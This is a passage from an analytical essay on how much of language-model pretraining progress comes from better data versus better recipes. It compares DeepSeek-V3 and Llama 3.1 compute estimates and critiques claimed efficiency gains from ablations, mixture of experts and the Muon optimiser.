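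Task scores, however, can vary between runs of the same recipe. The nanochat team ran the ClimbMix recipe seven times and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the runs fell short of GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Shuffling the data in a different order could be enough to change the result. A gain of 1.4 times on a measure this noisy needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### The case that most progress is data

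In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that growth in compute does not explain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to datasets that are larger and much closer to the tasks people test.

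Millidge also points to spending on data. He puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. Developers probably wouldn't pay that much for data that didn't help.

He says he has no detailed evidence and is relying on experience. Comparing finished models rarely resolves such arguments. The comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 2 cannot, because a larger dataset also means more training compute, and Qwen3's post-training was different too. A commenter on Byrnes's article offered a similar comparison in support of the opposite view. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, and the commenter could find no benchmark-targeted data that would explain the result. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text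 from books.

Millidge therefore proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, at the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### A grid of recipes and datasets

A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a fuller version in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and filters it much more carefully.

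Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They used the same tokenizer throughout and chose the best balance of model size and training tokens for each combination. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. To measure the gain from a newer recipe or dataset, they looked for the smallest budget at which it matched the older one's score.

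At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0 times over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7 times. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. Efficiency gains multiply, so comparing their logarithms is fairer, and on that scale data accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

Even two-thirds assumes that the two gains multiply cleanly, and they do not. Their product is 44. When Patel and Han changed recipe and dataset together, they measured 1.57 times a year, which is only about 15 times over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and dataset, the division of that 15 depends on which change comes first:

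| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4 | 3.7 | 52% |

Data contributes at least half either way, so the experiment supports Millidge, but it does not give a precise share.

Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. But the grid has only one run per combination, at a lower budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a good overall fit can hide a large overlap between the gains from the newest recipes and those from the newest data.

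The published error bars also understate the uncertainty in the recipe gains. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they expect that more thorough tuning could change the results. They add that many better recipes also keep large training runs stable or make them affordable. An experiment with small models cannot measure these benefits.

### How developers use the data

Gundlach had challenged the data view six months before Patel and Han published. He compared Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, trained on FineWeb-Edu, with the originals on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The largest GPT-2 saw about 100 billion tokens in training if it made around ten passes over its data, and Karpathy matched its score with fewer than 30 billion. He needed fewer than 10 billion to match the smallest GPT-2, which suggests a roughly tenfold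 gain.

GPT-2 was trained on the same text repeatedly, while the reproductions mostly used each piece of text once. Karpathy also chose a better balance between model size and training tokens. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with a larger dataset of the same quality, and he suspects that better text alone accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4.

The grid experiment removes most of this difference in how the data is used. At 10^19 FLOP and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, so even the small 2019 dataset would have enough text to avoid repeats. Patel and Han still found a 12-fold gain from data, well above Gundlach's estimate.

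The joint gain in the grid is only 15, while nanochat's gain over the original GPT-2 is 27 to 44. Both measurements can be correct. One reason for the difference could be that a 2019 recipe with a sensible model size and no repeated text is already more efficient than the real GPT-2 was. The other likely reason is the choice of test.

### Better for which test?

How a dataset ranks depends on the test. In Patel and Han's grid, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's main advance was a wider mix of sources rather than better filtering. It includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates, few of which help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile could easily have ranked above OpenWebText on a test of programming or law.

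Newer datasets have the opposite advantage. Their creators often train a classifier to select the text that most improves a model's performance, so the choice of data depends partly on results on tests like those in OLMES. Gundlach raises the same concern about FineWeb-Edu, which may simply be closer to HellaSwag's questions than ordinary web text is. He is more willing to believe that data explains most of the progress on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

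Millidge acknowledges this. He expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but hardly anyone wants a model for that. Counting a shift of training data towards useful work as progress is reasonable if the goal is to forecast how well AI will do such work. However, a 12-fold efficiency gain on easy multiple-choice questions may not apply to everything else a model does.

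It is also unclear whether the gain survives at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have limited capacity, and that large models can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens would have to repeat it many times. On the other hand, the experiment left out the data that developers now pay the most for, including expert-written examples, and it did not test text generated by other models. Patel and Han would like to see the grid repeated at larger compute budgets. Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is nearly 400,000 times what their biggest runs used.

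## Training compute disclosed by DeepSeek, Meta and other open-weight developers

No outside researcher can afford to repeat the data experiments at the scale of a leading model. But some developers of such models release the parameters with a technical report, and an outsider can use the best of these reports to calculate the training compute to within about 10%. Two of the most detailed reports describe Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December.

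DeepSeek trained a model that did better than Meta's on most tests, using about an eleventh of the compute. Compounded over a year, that saving would imply a roughly 300-fold efficiency gain, which can't be right. The compute figures are sound, but extrapolating a trend from them is a mistake.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its pre-training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives

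6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states the same total. The two models' training compute differs by a factor of 11.5, almost entirely because of the difference in active parameters. Their token counts differ by only 5%.

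The 6ND formula leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, includes it. For sequences of 4,096 tokens, the paper gives 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 222 billion under 6ND, and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 2,430 billion. Meta used sequences twice as long for most of Llama's pre-training, and at that length a benchmarking guide from NVIDIA implies about 2,650 billion operations per token. Meta used between 10 and 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek, depending on the method of counting.

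The omission matters more when developers train on very long text. DeepSeek extended its model's context window from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in a separate stage after pre-training. That stage used about 4% as many chip hours as pre-training but processed less than 1% as many tokens.

### Checking the result against chip hours

Chip hours provide another way to calculate training compute. Multiplying chip time in seconds by the chip's peak speed gives the maximum number of operations a run could have done. Multiplying that by utilisation, the share of peak speed the run achieved, gives the actual number. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and twice that in FP8, an 8-bit format.

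Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all sizes of Llama 3.1, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Dividing the model's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by that time gives 341 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H100's peak. Meta reports 38 to 43% for its main training configurations. Counting attention as NVIDIA does raises the calculated figure to 38%, and lost time probably explains much of the remaining gap. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, including 148 caused by faulty chips.

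DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and reports 2.664 million chip hours for pre-training. The later training stages bring the total to 2.788 million.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Compute from 6ND | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip hours | 2.664 million (pre-training) | 30.84 million |
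| Average speed per chip, from the rows above | 343 trillion per second | 341 trillion per second |
| Share of BF16 peak | 35% | 35% |
| Utilisation the developer reports | 39 or 44% | 38 to 43% |

Zhao and colleagues give two utilisation figures for DeepSeek-V3, counting attention differently in each. At their 250 billion operations per token, the chip hours imply 39% utilisation, the same as their lower figure.

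This match is so exact that it probably isn't an independent check. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the reported 2.664 million. The company may have multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours it used. If the run was as smooth as DeepSeek claims, with no rollbacks to an earlier saved version, the total can't have left out much time.

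Even a large error would not reverse the comparison. If every H800 had run continuously at its full FP8 rate, which no real training run comes near, 2.664 million GPU-hours would have provided 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still only half of what Meta used.

Training also ran at almost the same average speed per chip for both models, although DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8 and Meta used BF16. The reduction in chip hours therefore came from doing fewer operations, and faster arithmetic made little or no net difference.

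In an outside check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours for DeepSeek-V3, and called the agreement with the reported figures "remarkably good". The agreement is partly luck, because the paper estimated the number of tokens by applying the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters. Applying the rule to only the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens and about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 20 times too low.

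Chip hours are a poor substitute for token counts when estimating training compute. Meta lists 1.46 million hours for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters. Assuming 40% utilisation, an outsider would estimate 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP from those hours. The 6ND formula, with 15 trillion training tokens, gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate from hours would be too high by a factor of almost three. If compute efficiency improves threefold a year, that error is about as large as a year of progress.

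### How DeepSeek-V3 compares with Llama 3.1

DeepSeek tested its base model, meaning the model before post-training, against those of Meta and Alibaba under identical conditions. Comparing base models leaves out most differences in post-training. A selection from the 32 tests shows how uneven the results were:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
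| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| Loss on the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |

DeepSeek treats score differences of up to 0.3 points as ties. By that rule, V3 beat Llama on 20 of 32 tests, tied on six and lost on six. Seven of the tests are in Chinese, which is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported. Without those seven, V3 beat Llama on 16 of 25.

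DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the choice of method affects the scores. For MMLU-Pro, it took the answer option to which each model assigned the highest probability, and Llama scored 52.8. Meta had Llama write out its reasoning and reported 61.6. V3's score of 64.4 is 11.6 points above DeepSeek's figure for Llama but only 2.8 above Meta's.

Llama predicted ordinary text slightly better, as the Pile result shows, so DeepSeek had not quite caught up as measured by loss. The difference is only about 1%, but loss falls slowly as compute rises. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, chosen for illustration, closing that gap would take about 25% more compute and reduce the saving from 11.5-fold to about 9-fold. DeepSeek's advantage was much larger in mathematics and programming, and it had raised the share of both in its training text.

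Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. Training its 72 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Llama's compute. The model beat Llama on 14 of the 32 tests and lost on 15, so choosing the right benchmarks could make the two look equal. But it scored 11 points lower than Llama on factual recall, where DeepSeek-V3, which has nine times as many total parameters as Qwen, scored about the same as Llama.

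### Why 300 times a year is not a trend

DeepSeek-V3 came out just over five months after Llama 3.1 405B. An 11.5-fold saving over that period compounds to about 300-fold over a year. If compute requirements kept falling at that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 4 × 10^19 FLOP by December 2026. That is slightly less compute than was used in the $73 nanochat run, which produced a model that barely beat GPT-2.

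The calculation wrongly treats a difference between two companies as progress over time. Meta could have built a mixture-of-experts model in 2024, since researchers had been using them for years, but it chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. If mixture of experts halves the compute requirement, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, that choice accounts for a factor of 2, leaving a factor of almost 6 for better data, tuning and everything else.

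A poor balance between parameters and data is not the explanation. Meta used scaling experiments with budgets up to 10^22 FLOP to estimate that the optimum for the final run was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and it came close to both. This estimate extrapolated 3,800-fold beyond the largest experiment and could have been wrong, but Meta found that performance near the optimum was not very sensitive to the exact balance.

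The release dates are also a weak guide to when each company settled on its methods. Meta's training text ended in December 2023, a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. The annual saving would be 11.5-fold if the two sets of methods were a year apart, and more than 100,000-fold if they were two and a half months apart.

By December 2024, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to match or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of these tests. That figure is an upper bound on the compute required, because a developer with better methods might have needed less.

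It also shows that two well-funded companies working at nearly the same time can differ about tenfold in the compute they need for similar results. This is direct evidence against the assumption in Ho and colleagues' statistical model that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one time.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 does not show how quickly the best developers were improving. DeepSeek reports that the post-trained version of V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which were already available when Meta released Llama 3.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute for these models. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used, then V3 is no more compute-efficient than GPT-4o.

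Compute figures for released models can also be higher than a capability requires, because developers often train small models for longer than is efficient. Meta says it did this because a small model costs less to run. Its 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scored 66.7 on MMLU. DeepSeek's report includes an experimental model that scored 67.5 with 20.9 billion active parameters and 540 billion training tokens, or about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The companies used different test set-ups, but a tenfold difference in compute is too large to dismiss, and some of it reflects Meta's decision to train for longer.

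### Pairs from the same developer

Comparing successive models from one developer avoids differences between companies. Scher used two of Alibaba's models to check his estimates of catch-up progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better. He estimated that training compute, including 10% for post-training, fell 11-fold, from 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the older model to 7.8 × 10^23 for the newer one. Because the newer model was also better, this implies that the compute needed to match the older model fell at a rate of at least 46-fold per year.

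Part of that improvement came from extra computation when the model answers questions. Scher compared the small new model in its reasoning mode, where it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, with the large older model, which generated 8.5 million. He estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run with the new model and $3.40 with the old one. But the two base models also performed about equally well, so reasoning does not explain the whole saving.

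The pair still gives a poor estimate of the annual rate. Alibaba switched from a dense model to one with only about 3 billion active parameters, a switch it can't repeat. It also used larger models to help train the small one, and the 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP figure excludes that compute. The comparison also covers only two models, although Scher chose them partly because both were unusually efficient when released, which makes them a fairer comparison than Llama and DeepSeek.

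Meta's successive Llama generations are harder to use for measuring efficiency because Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2. Inferring an efficiency gain from its better scores requires knowing how much Llama 2 would have improved with 50 times the compute. Meta says the architecture hardly changed and credits the gains mainly to better data and larger scale. One small improvement that is easy to measure is the new tokenizer, which fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into each token, up from 3.17, so the same training compute covers 24% more text.

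Comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, released three months later, is more revealing because the model sizes stayed the same. Meta reports that before post-training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 on MMLU in both versions, and the 70-billion-parameter model went from 79.5 to 79.3. With post-training, the smaller model's MATH score rose from 29.1 in Llama 3 to 51.9 in Llama 3.1, just above the 51.0 that the larger Llama 3 model had scored.

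On MATH alone, Meta's small July model matched its large April model with about a ninth of the pre-training compute, which annualises to an efficiency gain of several thousand times. On MMLU-Pro, the small July model scored 48.3, far below the large April model's 63.4, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored lower than its own predecessor. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, so even the gain on MATH depended on a much larger training run.

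### What a longer interval changes

Epoch AI compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which came out a little over five years earlier and used similar training compute. Multiplying GPT-3's parameters by its training tokens and by six gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate that compute efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 5 a year implies that GPT-3's methods would have needed 37 to 4,300 times as much compute to match gpt-oss-20b's score on MMLU.

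The range for the total is wide, but the annual rate varies by a factor of only 2.5. A threefold error in the total changes the annual rate by about 24%, whereas the same error in the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama would change the annual rate 13-fold.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Saving in training compute | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 5 times | Over 10,000 |
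| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B (MATH only) | 3 | 9 times | Several thousand |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 11.5 times | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | 11 times | 46 |
| GPT-3 | gpt-oss-20b | 62 | 37 to 4,300 times | 2 to 5 |

The annual rate falls as the interval between releases gets longer. The savings in the first four rows are all between 5 and 12 times, and the annual rates differ mainly because the intervals do. We would expect this pattern if people notice pairs of models with a large saving and then annualize it over whatever time separated the releases.

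The long comparison also has weaknesses that would make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so part of the gain comes from the Chinchilla correction. The newer model is also a reasoning model that probably learned from larger ones, and it had five more years of test material to train on. Even so, 2 to 5 times a year is far more believable than any other rate in the table.

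### What the reports disclose

DeepSeek and Meta publish enough to calculate pre-training compute and check it, though the details are spread over several documents:

| Information | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Total training FLOP | No, but Zhao and colleagues give FLOP per token | Yes |
| Chip hours | Separate figures for three stages | One total for each model size |
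| Speed per chip | In Zhao and colleagues' paper | For three configurations |
| Training text | General description | Shares by broad subject |
| Compute for earlier experiments | Excluded from the chip hours | Budget range for scaling experiments, but no total |

Both reports are much weaker on training data. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, Meta's paper gives no details about its training data. This is a little harsh, since the paper describes its filters at length and gives a breakdown of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. But nobody could rebuild the dataset from that description. Also according to the index, Meta has released code for running the model but not for training it. An outsider can therefore work out how much compute Meta used but can't repeat the run to see which part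 of the training recipe mattered.

Most other open-weight developers disclose less. Islam and Zaman's audit suggests that an outsider can usually apply the 6ND formula but can check the result far less often. Wan and colleagues found some companies becoming less transparent, but the index they used covers both open and closed developers, so the finding is only weak evidence that open-weight reports are getting worse.

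Parameter and pre-training token counts also account for less of the total training compute when developers do more post-training. DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip hours of post-training for V3, less than 0.2% of the total, so the two counts cover nearly all the compute it reports. For a model that goes through long reinforcement learning, they could leave out a large part of the compute. One such model is xAI's Grok 4, which Scher singles out for its heavy use of post-training compute.

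## Controlled comparisons inside developers' reports

A developer can train a model twice, changing only one thing between runs. DeepSeek and Meta both describe such experiments, at much larger scales than academic groups can afford. DeepSeek's largest took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7,000 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's grid of recipes and datasets. However, developers seldom express the results as a multiple of compute, and they choose which results to publish.

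### Two changes in DeepSeek-V3

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek describes testing two changes at two model sizes each.

One is multi-token prediction. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. DeepSeek added a small module that also predicts the token after that, so the model learns more from the same text. The module can be discarded after training, as DeepSeek did for these tests.

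The other change is to load balancing. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If it keeps choosing the same experts, the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek removed the penalty and instead adjusted a bias for each expert to keep the load even.

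| Change | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Loss on the Pile | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 2.4 / 15.7 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.729 → 0.729 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 25.4 → 31.4 |
| Multi-token prediction | 20.9 / 228.7 billion | 540 billion | 0.658 → 0.657 | 67.5 → 66.6 | 44.5 → 53.7 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| Balancing without a penalty | 2.4 / 15.7 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.727 → 0.724 | 51.0 → 51.8 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 27.1 → 29.6 |
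| Balancing without a penalty | 20.9 / 228.7 billion | 578 billion | 0.656 → 0.652 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 70.7 → 74.5 |

DeepSeek gives no compute-equivalent gain for either change, but its baselines allow a rough estimate. In the load-balancing test, the larger baseline used 3.8 times as much compute as the smaller one, and its loss was 0.071 lower. At that rate, the improvements of 0.003 and 0.004 are equivalent to using 6 to 8% more compute. This is probably too low. The smaller baseline trained on 554 tokens per active parameter and the larger one on 28, so some of the difference in loss comes from a better balance of parameters and data. A scaling exponent of 0.05 gives 9 to 13% instead. The compute-equivalent gain for each change is therefore about 1.1 times.

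Multi-token prediction is harder to convert into a compute gain, because it hardly changed the loss but raised eight of nine task scores at each model size. For the larger model, the same conversion method gives a gain of 1.6 times on HumanEval but 0.94 times on MMLU, where its score fell slightly.

The HumanEval result is also noisy. The two large baselines have the same number of parameters, yet the one trained on 7% more text scored lower, 40.2 compared with 44.5. DeepSeek may have changed other settings between them, but if chance explains the difference, it can also explain a good part of the improvement from multi-token prediction. The tables give one score for each model, with no error bars.

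*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's ablation does not account for the training time the extra module adds. In the full-size V3, the module adds one layer to the existing 61 and a second pass through the output layer, which together require roughly 4% more arithmetic. The percentage increase is probably larger in the small test models, where the output layer makes up more of the total.

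DeepSeek ran smaller experiments to find the reason for the load-balancing gain. The original penalty required an even load within each sequence of text, and DeepSeek tried one that required it only across each batch. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.258 with the sequence penalty and 2.253 with either the batch penalty or no penalty. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The improvement therefore seems to come from letting experts specialise within a sequence, and a developer could get it without DeepSeek's method.

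### Savings that leave the operation count unchanged

DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This saves time, but it can't produce a compute-equivalent gain, because training takes as many operations as before. If the coarser numbers raise the loss, compute efficiency falls. With an exponent of 0.05, offsetting a 0.25% higher loss would take about 5% more compute.

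The time saved was also smaller than the chip's peak speeds would allow. DeepSeek explains that the software has to read 16-bit values from memory, convert them to 8 bits, write them back, and read them again before multiplying. It also has to convert some of them again during the backward pass. This overhead helps explain why DeepSeek's chips ran no faster on average than Meta's.

DeepSeek's best-known claim about its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, is that it cost 42.5% less to train than DeepSeek 67B, an older dense model, measured in chip hours for the same amount of text. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so each token takes 69% fewer operations than in a dense model with 67 billion. Mixture-of-experts models such as V2 use chips less fully, partly because they have to send tokens between chips to reach the right experts, so chip hours fell by less than operations did.

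V2 also performed better than DeepSeek 67B, but it had a new attention design and trained on a larger, newer dataset. The 42.5% saving is per token, and the old recipe could have needed more or less compute to match V2's performance than that figure implies. DeepSeek likewise credits V3's improvement over V2 to architecture, scale and better data, without separating their effects.

### Meta's scaling experiments

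Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta needed to know how large a model to build with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a series of fixed budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget, a smaller model could train on more text. Meta fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best balance between model size and data. It then fitted a formula to those points:

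best number of tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta reports that its formula gives 16.55 trillion tokens for the final run. The printed constants give about 10.5 trillion, and the exponent would have to be about 0.538 to produce Meta's figure. An outsider therefore can't rely on the published formula at this scale.

The experiments also show how one recipe's loss falls over a 1,700-fold range of compute. If Meta later trained models with a new recipe at the same compute budgets and tested them on the same text, comparing the two curves would give the compute-equivalent gain. Other developers don't have Meta's held-out text, but they could use ARC Challenge, a public set of science questions. Meta plotted the probability its models gave to the correct answers against compute. Another developer could measure this probability for its own small models and compare the results with Meta's chart.

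Meta also used the small runs to predict the final model's ARC Challenge score. It estimated how the probability of correct answers would change with compute, then used the small models and Llama 2 to convert that probability into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is encouraging for anyone estimating what an old recipe would have achieved with more compute. But Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.3% on this test in DeepSeek's evaluation, which is so close to the maximum that even a large error in the predicted probability would barely change the score.

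In another of Meta's experiments, a gain almost disappeared with scale. Near the end of training, developers often anneal a model, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero while training on especially good data. Meta tried annealing on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks. The scores of its 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but its 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Someone who saw only the smaller model's results would have greatly overestimated how much this data helps a frontier model.

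### How much mixture of experts saves

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts gives a gain of about 2x. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes raises this to perhaps 3x because a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3 includes refinements that Gundlach and colleagues did not consider. Byrnes presents the higher figure as an outsider's impression. Developers' claims often sound larger because they describe the cost per token. For example, DeepSeek says that V3 cost much less to train per trillion tokens than a dense model with 72 or 405 billion parameters.

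How DeepSeek-V3 compares with a dense model depends on the dense model's size. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, as many as V3 uses for each token, would take about the same compute to train on the same text, but would almost certainly be worse because it has far fewer parameters to store what it learns. A dense model with V3's full 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3 but take 18 times the compute.

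The compute-equivalent gain is therefore probably between 1 and 18 times. If V3 performed as well as a dense model with 158 billion parameters, the geometric mean of 37 and 671 billion, the gain would be 4.3 times for the same amount of training text. This figure is only an illustration. Measuring the actual gain would require training dense models on the same data with equal care.

One reason to expect a gain well below 18 is that each expert learns from only a small part of the text, while every parameter in a dense model learns from all of it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert sees about 3% of the tokens.

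Sparser models have a higher ceiling. DeepSeek's later V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters, a total-to-active ratio of 22, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, a ratio of 33. An estimate based on older, less sparse models may therefore be too low for current ones. This would fit the newer studies Forethought cites, in which the advantage exceeds 2 and grows with compute.

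V3's advantage over the dense model is smaller at equal chip hours, because sending tokens between chips takes time. At equal memory, the dense model may even perform better, since V3 has to store all 671 billion parameters. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't account for communication time or memory.

### Muon and the claim of twofold efficiency

An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It takes a running average of recent gradients, which can be written as

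M = UΣVᵀ

where Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces this with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction has the same strength and a few strong ones don't dominate.

The best-known claim about the Muon optimiser comes from *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), by Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI. In their scaling experiments, Muon needed 51.9% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a 1.93-fold gain in compute efficiency. *Muon* (2025) tested the optimiser with mixture-of-experts models and reported almost the same saving, which grew slightly with model size.

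Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that many claims of this size came from poorly tuned baselines (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025). They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimiser twice as fast as the original recipe would therefore be no faster than the tuned one.

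Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. They adjusted one setting at a time until no further change improved the result, and repeated this for six combinations of model size and training length. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Muon and similar optimisers were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times on the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the most text. Moonshot's experiments had used only the Chinchilla amount of text.

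These results count the tokens needed to reach a given loss and leave out the optimiser's own arithmetic. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that good software can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead near 10% would cancel a 1.1-times gain.

The overhead can be lower in a large run, because the optimiser runs once per batch and large runs use large batches. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate of 0.5% for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. It also notes that the software then available made many chips repeat the same work, so the actual overhead would be much higher. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA have since developed a method that gives each chip whole layers to update.

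### Why the checks disagree

In the independent benchmark, Wen and colleagues tuned the optimisers thoroughly only on models of up to about 500 million parameters, then extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. If those extrapolated settings suited AdamW better than Muon, they could explain some of the decline from 1.4 to 1.1. The benchmark's largest run used only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

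Batch size may matter more than either limit. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch and Wen's used at least 400,000.

Khona and colleagues tested much larger batches and models. In their cleanest comparison, they trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens with each optimiser. Both runs used batches of 25 million tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss and scored higher on average in most areas:

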